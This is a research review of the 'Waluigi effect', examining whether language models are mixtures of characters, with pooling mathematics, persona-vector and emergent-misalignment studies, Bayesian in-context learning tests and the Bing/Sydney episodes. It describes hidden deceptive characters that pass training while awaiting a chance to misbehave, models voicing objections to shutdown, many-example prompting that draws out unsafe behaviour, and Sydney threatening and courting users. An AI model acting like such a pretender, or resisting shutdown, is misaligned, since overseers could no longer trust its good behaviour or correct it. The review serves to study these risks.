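One candidate is the source of the training text. Wolf and colleagues suggest this when they introduce their mixture, and sources have the advantage of existing outside the model. In Andreas's imaginary encyclopedia, each article had one author of a definite type. But on the web, a source could be a website, a writer or a single document, and each choice gives a different α. Reinforcement learning also changes a model's probabilities without adding text from any source.

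Another option is to count something as a character only if researchers can find it in the network's internal activity and change the output by changing it. This makes claims about characters testable. But the characters found this way may not be the components of a weighted sum over texts, because a network could represent politeness, for example, as a quantity that it adjusts from word to word.

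The last is predictive usefulness. We could prefer a split with a few characters whose habits stay the same in new contexts, much as a statistician chooses between models that fit the existing data equally well. Marks and colleagues rely on this kind of usefulness when they recommend reasoning about an AI assistant's psychology in human terms. If usefulness is the standard, there may be no precise answer to whether a hidden character has 1% or 3% of the weight, because both might predict equally well.

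### A weighted sum or a multiplicative pool

The characters might also combine in some way other than a sum. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, compare two rules for combining distributions P₁, …, Pₙ with weights w₁, …, wₙ that add up to one:

- a linear pool, P(o) = w₁P₁(o) + … + wₙPₙ(o)
- a logarithmic pool, P(o) = P₁(o)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^wₙ / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one

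The mixture used so far is a linear pool. Lee and colleagues liken it to a random dictatorship, in which a lottery picks one component to determine the output alone. In a logarithmic pool, every component influences every output, and a component that gives an output a probability near zero can bring that output's pooled probability near zero too.

The two Bobs show the difference. The table gives the probability that the next sentence is deviant when each Bob has a weight of one half, c = 0.001 and h = 0.1.

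| Context | Weighted sum | Pool with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.05% | 1.04% |
| One deviant sentence | 9.9% | 1.04% |
| 100 compliant sentences | 0.1% | 1.04% |

In the sum, one lapse gives the secret croissant-lover 99% of the weight, while in the pool each Bob keeps half the weight whatever the context contains. If the Bobs themselves reacted to earlier sentences, the pool's output would change too, but neither Bob could gain more weight than the other, because the pooling formula has no rule for how the context changes the weights, as Bayes' rule does for a sum.

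The last step of a language model seems to fit a logarithmic pool better than a mixture. The softmax exponentiates the network's raw scores, or *logits*, so adding scores multiplies probabilities. Lee and colleagues note that a network whose logits are a sum of parts is, for this reason, a logarithmic pool of those parts. Nardo's post describes the model's logits as a linear interpolation of the characters' logits, which is a pool, but its argument about evidence requires a weighted sum of probabilities, which is a mixture. If the description of the logits were correct and the weights were fixed, a lapse wouldn't eliminate the sincere Bob.

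The softmax doesn't rule out a mixture, because a network could calculate the weighted sum of the characters' probabilities in its earlier layers and then output the logarithms as logits.

The way a model splits into a pool of components isn't unique either. Lee and colleagues prove that if every outcome is possible under a distribution, we can split it by logarithmic pooling into as many different components as we like. For example, a model that misbehaves 1% of the time has odds of 1 to 99. We can split it into one component with ten times those odds, which misbehaves about 9% of the time, and another with a tenth of those odds, which misbehaves about 0.1% of the time. Pooling the two equally gives the original 1%. This works for any trait and any model, so in this sense every model contains a luigi and a waluigi, even one whose sentences are independent of one another.

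### The Waluigi effect in a pool

Lee and colleagues prefer the logarithmic pool because its components can all benefit from it. They define a component's utility from an outcome as the logarithm of the probability the component assigns to that outcome. A component benefits if its average utility is higher when the pool produces the outcomes than when the component produces them by itself. No linear pool can benefit one component without harming another, but a logarithmic pool can benefit all of them if there are at least three possible outcomes.

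They choose this utility because developers train language models to maximise the log-probability of text. But that training applies to the model as a whole and doesn't require any part of it to benefit, so the result isn't evidence that real models are logarithmic pools.

The theorem on the Waluigi effect covers the case where the luigi's weight rises by δ while the model's output stays nearly the same. Each component has a profile v, which is the logarithm of its probabilities minus the average of that logarithm under the pool. The profile shows which outputs the component favours. A component is anti-aligned with the luigi if the inner product of their profiles, weighted by the pool's probabilities, is negative. For small changes, the change in the model's log-probabilities is the sum of the profiles, each multiplied by the change in its component's weight. If the size of this sum can't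 exceed ε and the luigi's extra weight alone would contribute more than that, changes in the other components' weights must offset part of the luigi's contribution.

The special case that gives the theorem its name, "Waluigi emergence", assumes that the waluigi is the only anti-aligned component and that no aligned component loses weight. Apart from a small error term, the waluigi's weight must then rise by at least

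(δ‖v_H‖² − ε‖v_H‖) / |⟨v_W, v_H⟩|

where H is the luigi, W is the waluigi, ‖v‖ is the size of a profile and ⟨v_W, v_H⟩ is the overlap. If δ is 0.1, ε is 0.05, the luigi's profile has size 2 and the overlap is −2, the waluigi gains at least 0.15.

Taken literally, these conditions contradict one another. The weights must add up to one, so if the luigi gains 0.1 and no other aligned component loses anything, the waluigi must lose at least 0.1. The result can be saved by taking the lost weight from a neutral component, which Lee and colleagues count as aligned and which has no overlap with the luigi. However, the theorem's general inequality also allows the weight to come from other well-behaved components. A developer could then replace one polite character with another without the waluigi necessarily gaining any weight.

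Even the rescued version doesn't establish the Waluigi effect as Nardo defines it. The analysis assumes that the output barely changes, so the waluigi's extra weight does little more than cancel the luigi's. It also covers only a single step with the earlier text held fixed, so it doesn't show that a prompt could bring the waluigi out more easily, or what the model would do after a deviant act. The limit on how much the output can change comes from the KL penalty that developers often use in training. If training may change the output by as much as δ‖v_H‖, the theorem no longer implies any gain for the waluigi.

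Lee and colleagues recommend "Waluigi shattering", in which a developer deliberately brings out the waluigi and then suppresses it, instead of only reinforcing the luigi. In their model, a developer can change the output only in certain directions, and can cut the probability of a bad outcome by at most ε times the length of that outcome's projection onto those directions. Bringing out the waluigi adds a direction, which can lengthen the projection. Suppose the bad outcome has a probability of 10%, ε is 0.1 and the projection has length 0.12. The largest possible cut is then about 1.2 percentage points. If the waluigi adds a perpendicular direction with a projection of 0.16, the total length rises to √(0.12² + 0.16²) = 0.2, and the largest possible cut rises to about 2 points.

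The comparison leaves out that the first step also changes the model's output. Training a model to misbehave makes the bad outcome more likely until the developer suppresses it. Lee and colleagues present the analysis as a theoretical baseline. They say "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are only heuristic names for components that needn't match anything identifiable in a real network.

### What researchers have found inside models

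Wolf and colleagues looked for signs of their mixture in two LLaMA models. They gave the models good and bad statements from Perez and colleagues' collection, recorded the network's internal representation of each statement's last token, and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Average accuracy across 100 behaviours was about 95% for both models, so the networks do represent the difference between good and bad statements. But a network with only one character would also need to represent that difference, at least to disagree with the bad statements, so the result doesn't help decide between discrete characters and continuous traits.

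Their step from these clusters to a mixture is doubtful. They write a representation as a good part plus a bad part, which the last layer adds before the softmax. They acknowledge that the softmax isn't linear, so the probabilities don't split the same way. Adding before the softmax gives a logarithmic pool rather than a mixture. To recover a sum, they expand the exponential as a series and assign the purely bad terms to the ill-behaved component. For a token whose bad part has a score of x, these terms add up to eˣ − 1 before normalisation. This is negative whenever x is below zero, so it can't be a probability.

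Work on *persona vectors*, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, supports describing a model by continuous traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, explains how researchers extract these vectors. They start with a description of a trait in ordinary language, record the network's internal activity when the model shows the trait and when it doesn't, and subtract the second average from the first. Adding the resulting vector to that activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Later researchers made vectors for both ends of each of the "Big Five" personality dimensions and found that they could combine them by simple arithmetic. This resembles Nardo's description of a character as a list of traits, each with a number. But a vector for present honesty doesn't distinguish a sincere character from a pretender who is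 telling the truth for now.

The best evidence for something like a discrete character comes from research on *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow harmful task makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features. The feature that most strongly steered the original model towards misalignment was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the training text. Among jailbreak prompts, it was most active on those meant to change the assistant's persona. OpenAI's researchers concluded that this feature, which they named the "toxic persona", represents a simulated character with consistent traits.

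*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found related features in four open-weight models. Training on misaligned data strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for the assistant's identity. By adjusting single features, the researchers made aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned models almost to normal. They searched a million web documents for text linked to the features that had these effects, and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This connects two of the candidate answers by tracing features inside the network to kinds of text in the training data. It supports describing a model in terms of both characters and traits, because sarcasm and deception are traits that many characters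 share.

A half-active toxicity feature could mean that the model gives a toxic character a 50% chance of being the writer, or that it is writing as a mildly toxic one. If the model is a weighted sum of characters, some replies should be fully toxic and others perfectly polite, whereas if toxicity is a continuous trait, most replies should be a little unpleasant. Wolf and colleagues report that, in their experiment with longer prompts, Llama 2 13B chat produced two kinds of reply, one showing the bad behaviour and one trying to avoid it. This is some evidence for a weighted sum, but they sorted the replies by hand into good and bad, which would hide any in between.

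Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, instructed three open-weight models to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and collected 1,200 replies for each role. For each role, they averaged the network's activity over the replies in which the model took on that role, then looked for the directions in which these averages differed most. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation, depending on the model. The main direction was very similar in all three models. It ran from roles such as bard and ghost to roles such as evaluator and reviewer, and the default assistant was close to the evaluator end. On most of the other main directions, the assistant was near the middle.

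These results support both views, because characters appear as points in a continuous space. They can't rule out discrete characters, since the method always produces continuous directions. It also averages over many replies, which could blend two separate characters into one intermediate point. The far end of the axis from the assistant has theatrical and fantastical characters, whereas Nardo's argument requires a villain who passes for a helpful assistant. Such a villain might well produce the same activity as the assistant and be very hard to distinguish from it in this space.

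The choice between discrete characters and continuous traits matters more for the sudden flip than for the asymmetry between lapses and compliant sentences. Suppose there is one Bob, whose lapse rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. The prior is a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 99.9, which has a mean of 0.1% and puts most of its weight near zero. If Bob's first sentence is a lapse, his expected lapse rate rises to about 1.1%, and it takes 999 compliant sentences to bring it back to 0.1%. A lapse counts for even more here than it did with two Bobs, but Bob is still expected to behave well about 99% of the time after it. A sudden flip requires the prior to have a second cluster of characters that misbehave much more often, with few in between.

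### What feedback training does to hidden characters

If there is such a cluster, training might remove it. Nardo thinks RLHF can't. One commenter objected that equal reward doesn't favour a deceptive character over a sincere one. The commenter said a character that acts like the luigi and later starts ranting about toaster ovens would also score well, but nobody worries that training will produce it. A character that never affects a reply during training gets no feedback of its own, so training doesn't strengthen it relative to the sincere character.

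The mathematics of a weighted sum supports the commenter. With a KL penalty, the best solution multiplies each character's weight by an average of factors that depend on the rewards for its replies. Two characters who give the same replies have the same average, so the ratio between their weights doesn't change.

Training changes which hidden characters remain. A pretender who lapses in one reply out of 10 has about one chance in 10^46 of getting through 1,000 replies without a lapse, while one who lapses in one reply out of 1,000 has a 37% chance, the same as a sincere character who slips as often. The pretenders that remain should lapse very rarely, or misbehave only in situations that never came up in training.

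Nardo replied by imagining 1,000 characters. When somebody starts killing those that behave badly, the rest notice and become deceptive to save themselves. Another commenter objected that the network contains no set of separate characters for training to select from. On this view, the network holds a single structure of beliefs, perhaps "99% I'm Luigi, 1% I'm Waluigi", and each training step changes the whole structure slightly.

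One reader suggested how training could strengthen a hidden character. Suppose some internal quantity X is always positive during training, and feedback strengthens a part of the network that turns a positive X into good behaviour. If an unusual prompt later makes X negative, the same part might produce the opposite behaviour just as strongly. The reader had checked a few pieces of this idea. A program trained to balance a pole became incompetent when an extra input moved far from its training value, and in a small version of GPT-2, the right prompt could push some normally negative neurons to positive values. Another commenter objected that the pole-balancing program had only become incompetent, whereas a waluigi has to be skilled at behaving badly.

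This mechanism could produce a Waluigi effect without a mixture. The bad behaviour would be an untested response of a single system, and that response has no prior weight in any ordinary sense. A lapse would be evidence that something in the context had made X negative, and the behaviour might end once that text was gone.

Nardo also cites experiments by Perez and colleagues in which models given more RLHF more often expressed some worrying preferences, such as not wanting to be shut down. That suggests RLHF can have bad effects, but a model that openly states a preference isn't hiding it. A sceptical commenter thought fine-tuning had made ChatGPT harder to manipulate, and proposed that Nardo register predictions and then test base and fine-tuned models blind.

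### Whether a trained model still predicts characters

A base model's probabilities estimate how a text would continue. Reinforcement learning changes them to favour replies that earn rewards, whether or not anyone would have written them. We can still split the resulting distribution into components, as we can with any distribution. But α no longer estimates how often a kind of character appears in text, so arguments based on patterns in fiction are weaker. One commenter concluded that RLHF should stop the Waluigi effect if it stops a model from simulating characters, but Nardo doubted that it does.

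There is some evidence that the characters survive later training. Lu and colleagues studied three models, one of which, Gemma 2 27B, has a public base version. The base version's main directions were nearly identical to those of the trained version. The base model read replies written by the trained model, so some of the similarity could come from the text, but the base model clearly represents these differences between characters. Lu and colleagues conclude that later training steers a model towards one region of the space but "only loosely tethers" it there. Vetter and colleagues' results also suggest that the characters survive, since training on misaligned data altered features for characters and for the assistant's identity.

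It is less clear how much of a model's behaviour its character explains. In ordinary chat replies, Lu and colleagues' persona directions accounted for 19% to 34% of the variation in the network's activity. The researchers think the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the replies, so the figure doesn't measure the character's share of behaviour. The forum post *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* applies Marks and colleagues' account to three alignment techniques and finds that the effect of each depends on this unknown share.

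Anthropic's *Persona selection model* raises two doubts about the company's own account. Training after the first stage might give a model goals beyond producing plausible text, along with agency that doesn't belong to any character. Models might also become less like characters as this training gets longer and more intensive. Lu and colleagues studied models from 2024 and 2025, so their results can't show whether this has happened in newer systems trained with much more reinforcement learning.

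If a model did acquire goals of this kind, one lapse could still outweigh many good replies. The calculation would be the same, with the likelihood ratio comparing a model that has such a goal with one that doesn't. But the rates c and h would depend on what training had rewarded, so nobody could estimate them by counting characters in novels who secretly rebel.

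## Do language models weigh their context as a Bayesian mixture would?

If a model's output is a mixture of characters with fixed lapse rates, like the two Bobs, the model should respond to its context in five measurable ways:

- Evidence adds up. Each lapse adds the same amount to the log-odds, so two lapses count for twice as much as one.
- Order makes no difference. A lapse in the first sentence and a lapse in the fiftieth have the same effect on what comes after both.
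- Text that the model writes itself causes no drift on average. If the secret croissant-lover has a prior weight of 1%, the average chance of a lapse is about 0.2% in the first sentence and still about 0.2% in the thousandth.
- Repeated examples of a behaviour produce an S-curve. The probability of the behaviour hardly moves at first, then rises quickly and levels off.
- A lower prior only delays the curve. If each example doubles the odds, prior odds that are 1,000 times lower take about ten more examples to overcome.

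Researchers have tested these predictions mostly on simple material such as coin tosses and yes-or-no questions, and the main tests used models from 2024 or earlier.

### Where the Bayesian account comes from

*In-context learning* is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no further training. If a prompt says that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie, GPT-3's most likely next word is "Polish". *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposed that the model infers what kind of text it is reading and continues accordingly. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits this paper with the first Bayesian explanation of the ability.

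Xie and colleagues argue that a network has to infer the kind of document to predict its text well, because a biography remains a biography from one sentence to the next. They modelled the training text as a mixture of *hidden Markov models*, processes that move between unseen states with fixed probabilities and produce a token at each step. They proved that a network which had learned this mixture perfectly would give the best possible answers as the number of examples in the prompt approached infinity.

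The proof requires each example to be distinctive enough that its evidence outweighs the error caused by joining separate examples into one prompt. Biographies don't jump from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi's name, and such jumps can make the network's inference about the kind of text less accurate. A lapse that provides 4.61 nats of evidence might outweigh this error when a compliant sentence that provides 0.104 nats doesn't, so offsetting one lapse could take more compliant sentences in an unnatural context.

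Xie and colleagues also trained small transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, on about 10 million tokens from a mixture of five such processes. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training text came from a single process or had random transitions, and when the prompt came from a process outside the training mixture. In these networks, the examples seem to have selected a pattern the network had already learned rather than taught it a new one.

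Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved a similar result for a finite number of examples and a network that makes small errors. Their result covers any mixture of distinguishable tasks that meets a few conditions. One is that every task gives every token at least some fixed minimum probability. Like a slip rate above zero, this minimum prevents any single token from ruling out a task.

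Wies and colleagues also cite experiments in which performance hardly fell when the examples in a prompt were given random labels. They take this as a sign that examples mainly identify the task. If so, a model may be influenced more by an example's subject and layout than by whether its answer is right, and a wrong answer would count for less than it does in the two-character calculation.

Both proofs show that if a model predicts a mixture well, it behaves as a Bayesian would. Neither shows that ordinary training text is such a mixture, or that a large language model predicts that text well enough for the result to apply.

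### The response to repeated examples

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for the probability of a behaviour after n examples of it. With two components, it is

(ρ₁p₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₂p₂^(Kn+1)) / (ρ₁p₁^(Kn) + ρ₂p₂^(Kn))

where ρ is a component's prior, p is the probability it gives to each example, and K adjusts for how informative the examples are. If K is 1 and the components are the two Bobs, with the pretender's prior at 1%, the chance that the next sentence is a lapse is 0.2% at first, 5.1% after one lapse and 9.9% after two. It can never exceed 10%, the pretender's reveal rate.

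They compared this formula with three others that don't assume Bayes' rule. They tested the formulas on small networks trained on the kind of artificial text that Xie and colleagues had used, fitting each formula to the first 5% of a curve and predicting the rest. The Bayesian formula's average error was 4.9%, and the others' were 6.2%, 8.1% and 11.4%. Its estimates of the priors were also roughly equal, which is correct because the training text drew equally on its five sources.

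The advantage disappeared on real models. Arora and colleagues fitted the formulas to seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and all four formulas had average errors of 16% or 17%. They say they haven't proved that language models are Bayesian, because other formulas fit equally well. An S-curve is also weak evidence that a model is Bayesian, since any system that adds a fixed amount to the log-odds for each example will produce one.

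Their results on training after the first stage are more informative. When they fine-tuned the small networks on one of the five sources, a little training sharply raised that source's prior but hardly changed the networks' predictions within each source. Larger networks needed more training before the prior moved. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, changed the predictions for every source, including the favoured one, and made all four formulas fit worse. So the prediction that training only delays the curve held for light fine-tuning but not for DPO.

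Arora and colleagues then compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The tuned version had a lower prior for unsafe behaviour, but enough examples still brought the estimated weight of that behaviour close to its maximum. Attacks that fill a prompt with examples of unwanted behaviour generally show the same pattern, having little effect at first and a large one later. These results fit Wolf and colleagues' conjecture that RLHF lowers α. The evidence that it also raises β, as they conjectured, is mixed, because the tuned version learned better from examples overall but not on the dataset of harmful requests.

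Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, changed the prior directly. They gave the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 yes-or-no questions with answers that fitted a trait such as narcissism, then measured the probability that its next answer would fit too. They also steered the model with a vector for the trait. In their formula, the log-odds of an answer that fits the trait are

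b + gNᵏ + am

where b is the log-odds from the prior, N is the number of examples and m is the strength of the steering. The constants g and a set the size of each effect, and k is less than one. Steering therefore changes the prior, while examples provide evidence.

Across five traits, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities at steering strengths that were not used to fit it. The formula did about as well on Llama 3.1 70B. As predicted, steering towards a trait shifted the S-curve to the left and steering away shifted it to the right. Very strong steering broke this pattern and reduced the model's answers to chance level.

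This is good evidence that the prior and the examples have separate effects that add together. It is weaker evidence for the shape of the curve, because the tests held out steering strengths, not numbers of examples. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted averages over 100 random sets of examples, so a single context could behave much less regularly. And they chose behaviours they expected the model to show almost every time after 128 examples, whereas a pretender with a reveal rate of 10% would never come near that level.

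The first prediction depends on k, which would be one if evidence simply added up. With k below one, each new example adds less than the one before, so lowering the prior raises the number of examples needed by a larger factor. If k were 0.5, doubling the prior log-odds against a trait would quadruple the number of examples needed to overcome it, rather than double the number.

Diminishing returns are stronger evidence against the assumption of two fixed characters than against Bayes' rule, because an exact Bayesian who treated traits as continuous would also show them. For the single Bob whose lapse rate could be anything, the beta prior with a mean of 0.1% gives odds of (0.1 + N) to 99.9 for another lapse after N lapses in a row. The log-odds then grow roughly as the logarithm of N, and the chance of another lapse reaches 50% only after about 100 lapses.

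### Text the model writes itself

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether a model's predictions drift as it adds to its own context. In one experiment, they showed models 50 tosses of a coin that came up heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. The models then continued the series many times. A Bayesian who knew only that the tosses came from one coin would give the same average chance of heads on every later toss, because invented tosses contain no new information about the coin.

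They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. When the models added 25 coin tosses, most results fell within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. When the models added 100, more results fell outside that range. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve instead, every model they tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version written in words, in which they read descriptions of 80 imaginary patients and invented 40 more.

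Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. They also explain that long continuations should do worse because a model can, at any step, stop treating the text as a series of coin tosses. If the chance of that is 1% per step, it is 22% within 25 steps and 63% within 100. They suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have done worse on coin tosses than the larger GPT-3 because of instruction tuning.

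These failures don't rule out every mixture. In text sampled from the model, the hidden character's average weight can't drift, but the average chance of a lapse can drift if the characters' habits change. A failed test therefore counts against a mixture of characters with fixed lapse rates, but not against one in which Bob's chance of a lapse can rise or fall over time.

A drift could also occur because a model handles long text poorly. Arora and colleagues found that many models' predictions got worse near the end of the context window, and used only the first 90% of it. If this decline raises the sincere Bob's slip rate from 0.1% to 1% late in a conversation, a lapse there multiplies the odds by 10 instead of 100.

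Later work applies the same property to beliefs stated in words. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) shows that if the property holds over a series of answers that a model generates to a question, the model's answer probabilities must settle towards a limit. *Martingale Score* (2025) proposes testing a model's reasoning by plotting the change in its stated probability against the probability it started with, then fitting a straight line. For a Bayesian, whose beliefs form a martingale, the slope is zero. A positive slope means that beliefs which start high tend to rise further. This tendency, called "belief entrenchment", would favour whichever character already had more weight. A lapse would take less weight from a sincere Bob who held 99% of it than Bayesian updating would, but once the pretender held most of the weight, good behaviour would also take less from him.

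### The order of examples

Xie and colleagues took ten sets of four examples and tried all 24 orders of each set. A transformer's accuracy varied by 10% to 40% between orders of the same examples, and they note that GPT-3 is similarly sensitive to order. The order of separately drawn examples should matter little to an exact Bayesian. But this was the smallest transformer they tested, and it reached only 60% accuracy even with 64 examples, so some of the variation may come from poor training.

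*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) points to a more general cause, which is that a language model's output depends on the positions of its tokens. Its method tries to make generation less dependent on order and filters out continuations that look non-Bayesian. This makes the Bayesian assumption safer to use and implies that an unmodified model doesn't fully meet it.

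According to *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025), order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction but not a good approximation to it. If a model's predictions stay close to the Bayesian ones, as measured by KL divergence, its total error over a text can remain small.

None of these results shows whether the latest examples count for more than earlier ones. Giving recent text extra weight would not always be a mistake. If Bob's character can change, an exact Bayesian should also give a lapse in the last sentence more weight than one 500 sentences ago.

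### Belief states in small networks

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for Bayesian updating inside a network. They trained a small transformer on text from a process with three hidden states and three tokens. For any text from this process, Bayes' rule gives the exact probability of each hidden state. These three probabilities are the *belief state*, which we can draw as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible texts form a fractal.

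Shai and colleagues then fitted a linear map from the network's 64-dimensional internal activity to the triangle, and the mapped points formed the fractal. This structure emerged gradually during training. A map fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%, while one fitted to shuffled belief states sent every point to the centre of the triangle. The network had therefore learned to track the correct probabilities, although it was trained only to predict the next token.

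A second process had 36 belief states, many of which gave the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. Distances between belief states explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while next-token predictions explained only 31%. A network could therefore track the difference between a good mimic and a sincere character before that difference visibly affected its output.

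However, Shai and colleagues knew the hidden states because they designed the process. Nobody has a similar list of the characters in ordinary text, so this method can't yet show whether a large model tracks the probability that its assistant is a pretender.

### How far the exchange rate could change

Some errors leave the exchange rate unchanged. Falck and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was overconfident after seeing only a few coin tosses. If a model overstates the evidence from every act by half, it still takes 44 compliant sentences to cancel one lapse, because the weight of each grows in the same proportion. But a lapse in the first sentence would raise the probability of the secret croissant-lover from 1% to 91% instead of 50%. If the model gave every act half its proper weight, the probability would rise to only 9%.

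Other errors affect the two kinds of act differently, or make their order matter. This table uses invented error sizes to show how many compliant sentences would cancel one lapse by the usual two Bobs if the sentences all came before it or all after it.

| How the model weighs the evidence | Compliant sentences before the lapse | Compliant sentences after the lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule with fixed rates | 44 | 44 |
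| All evidence shrinks as the total number of acts grows | 44 | 44 |
| Each kind of act has its own diminishing returns | about 1,900 | about 1,900 |
| Later acts count for less than earlier ones | 22 | about 2,000 |
| Evidence fades by 2% with each new sentence | 114 | 31 |
| The model overestimates the slip rate tenfold | 24 | 24 |

The three rows after Bayes' rule extend Bigelow and colleagues' diminishing returns to a mixed conversation in different ways, with k at 0.5. Their own derivation applies one discount to all the evidence in the context, which would leave the exchange rate at 44. But every example in their prompts fitted the trait, so their data can't distinguish between the three extensions. Measuring the exchange rate would require putting compliant and deviant examples in the same context and varying their numbers and order.

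When evidence fades with distance, compliant sentences after a lapse offset it more easily than compliant sentences before it. If evidence lost 3% of its weight per sentence instead of 2%, no amount of earlier compliance could offset a new lapse, but about 28 compliant sentences after it would.

The last row concerns rare events. A model will treat each lapse as weaker evidence if it overestimates how often sincere people lapse, and as stronger evidence if it underestimates this. Tests of average accuracy could miss such an error. Suppose a model ignores a lapse in the first sentence. Its prediction for the second sentence is then about 0.12 nats worse than the Bayesian one, but only 0.2% of conversations start with a lapse, so the average difference is about 0.0002 nats. A model could therefore be close to Bayesian in the sense of *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* and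 still respond wrongly to the one act on which Nardo's argument depends.

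## What happens in real models after one deviant act?

Nardo's main evidence that a flip lasts came from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, which insulted, threatened and courted some of its first users in February 2023. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* claims that "we never observe the chatbot switching back" to polite behaviour. Researchers have since run controlled experiments on how errors, bad examples and unusual conversations affect what a model writes next. These experiments provide more evidence about how models leave their intended behaviour than about how they return to it.

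### The Bing conversations

Nardo's examples came from a forum post, *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, whose author kept adding new cases. The author wasn't certain that all of them were real, but included only those with screenshots. In the case Nardo singles out, a user asked where the second *Avatar* film was showing nearby. The chatbot argued that the year was 2022, suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, and complained that the user had "not been a good user".

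A collection like this can make lapses look permanent even if most aren't. Suppose 90% of lapses end after one hostile reply, the other 10% last for ten, and each hostile reply has a 1% chance of prompting the user to post the conversation. Users are then almost ten times as likely to post a long case as a short one, so long cases make up about half of the collection. A screenshot may also stop just before the chatbot recovers.

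The lapses were also hard to reproduce. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, found that reusing prompts from reported cases never seemed to work, and wondered whether the chatbot was learning or Microsoft was updating it. He finally triggered a lapse by asking about a user who had published the chatbot's rules.

The transcript in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023), published about two weeks before Nardo's post, contradicts Nardo's "never". The chatbot first wrote that it was happy with its rules. When Roose asked about its hidden dark side, it wrote that it wanted to be free. About an hour into the conversation, it declared that it loved him. Its next 14 replies all returned to love or to being with him, even though Roose asked to change the subject and brought up films and programming languages.

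Roose then asked it to switch back into search mode and help him buy a rake. It gave several paragraphs of ordinary advice about rakes, and when he thanked it, it replied politely. When Roose remarked that it seemed to want to talk about something else, it started talking about love again.

This transcript fits a character that depends heavily on the user's latest message better than it fits either version of the hidden character. If the chatbot were a pretender with a reveal rate of 10% per reply, the probability of 14 deviant replies in a row would be one in 10^14. A character that had permanently stopped pretending would explain the 14 replies, but not the helpful advice about rakes. Roose's request for that advice named the role that Microsoft intended, and the web search probably added ordinary gardening text to the context. But this is one conversation, and two polite replies are too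 few to show that the chatbot could have recovered permanently.

Microsoft gave a similar explanation in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing. It reported that problems arose in sessions of 15 or more questions. Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's questions. Microsoft had an interest in describing the problem as rare, and the post gives no count of lapses or recoveries.

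In a follow-up post, Microsoft announced a limit of five turns per session, where a turn is one question and one reply. It reported that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The limit probably prevented many lapses, but it also kept users from seeing whether the chatbot would recover from one over a longer conversation.

### Errors that lead to more errors

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) examined false statements, which are easier to count than changes of character. It introduced three sets of questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly. The models often supported a wrong answer with an explanation that contained at least one false claim. Yet ChatGPT could separately identify 67% of its own mistakes, and GPT-4 could identify 87%.

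Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models over-commit to early mistakes and so make further mistakes that they would otherwise avoid. Nardo's argument predicts this kind of effect, but the effect can occur without a change of character. Once a model has given a wrong answer, any explanation that supports the answer will probably contain something false. To show that the mistake had changed the model's character, a researcher would have to ask about an unrelated subject next and see whether the model was less truthful there too.

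Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how often one unsupported claim follows another in long factual answers. In the smallest model of the open-weight Qwen3 family, with 0.6 billion parameters, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. The rate of unsupported claims after supported ones fell from 74% in the smaller model to 29% in the larger one. If the 1.71 and the 29% come from the same answers, one unsupported claim raises the chance of another from 29% to about 50% in the larger model.

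For the two Bobs, the corresponding ratio is about 27, because the chance of a lapse in the second sentence is 5.1% after a lapse in the first and about 0.19% after a compliant first sentence. We should expect a much smaller ratio for factual errors, because even a sincere writer often makes them. The ratio for factual errors also increases with model size, which fits the arithmetic, since an error should count for more when ordinary errors are rarer. But this is only weak support, because a ratio often rises when its denominator falls.

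The correlation doesn't show that one error causes the next, because a model may know little about a subject and so make several errors about it independently. Chakrabarti tried to control for difficulty by using only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, but some of those answers would still have been harder to get right than others.

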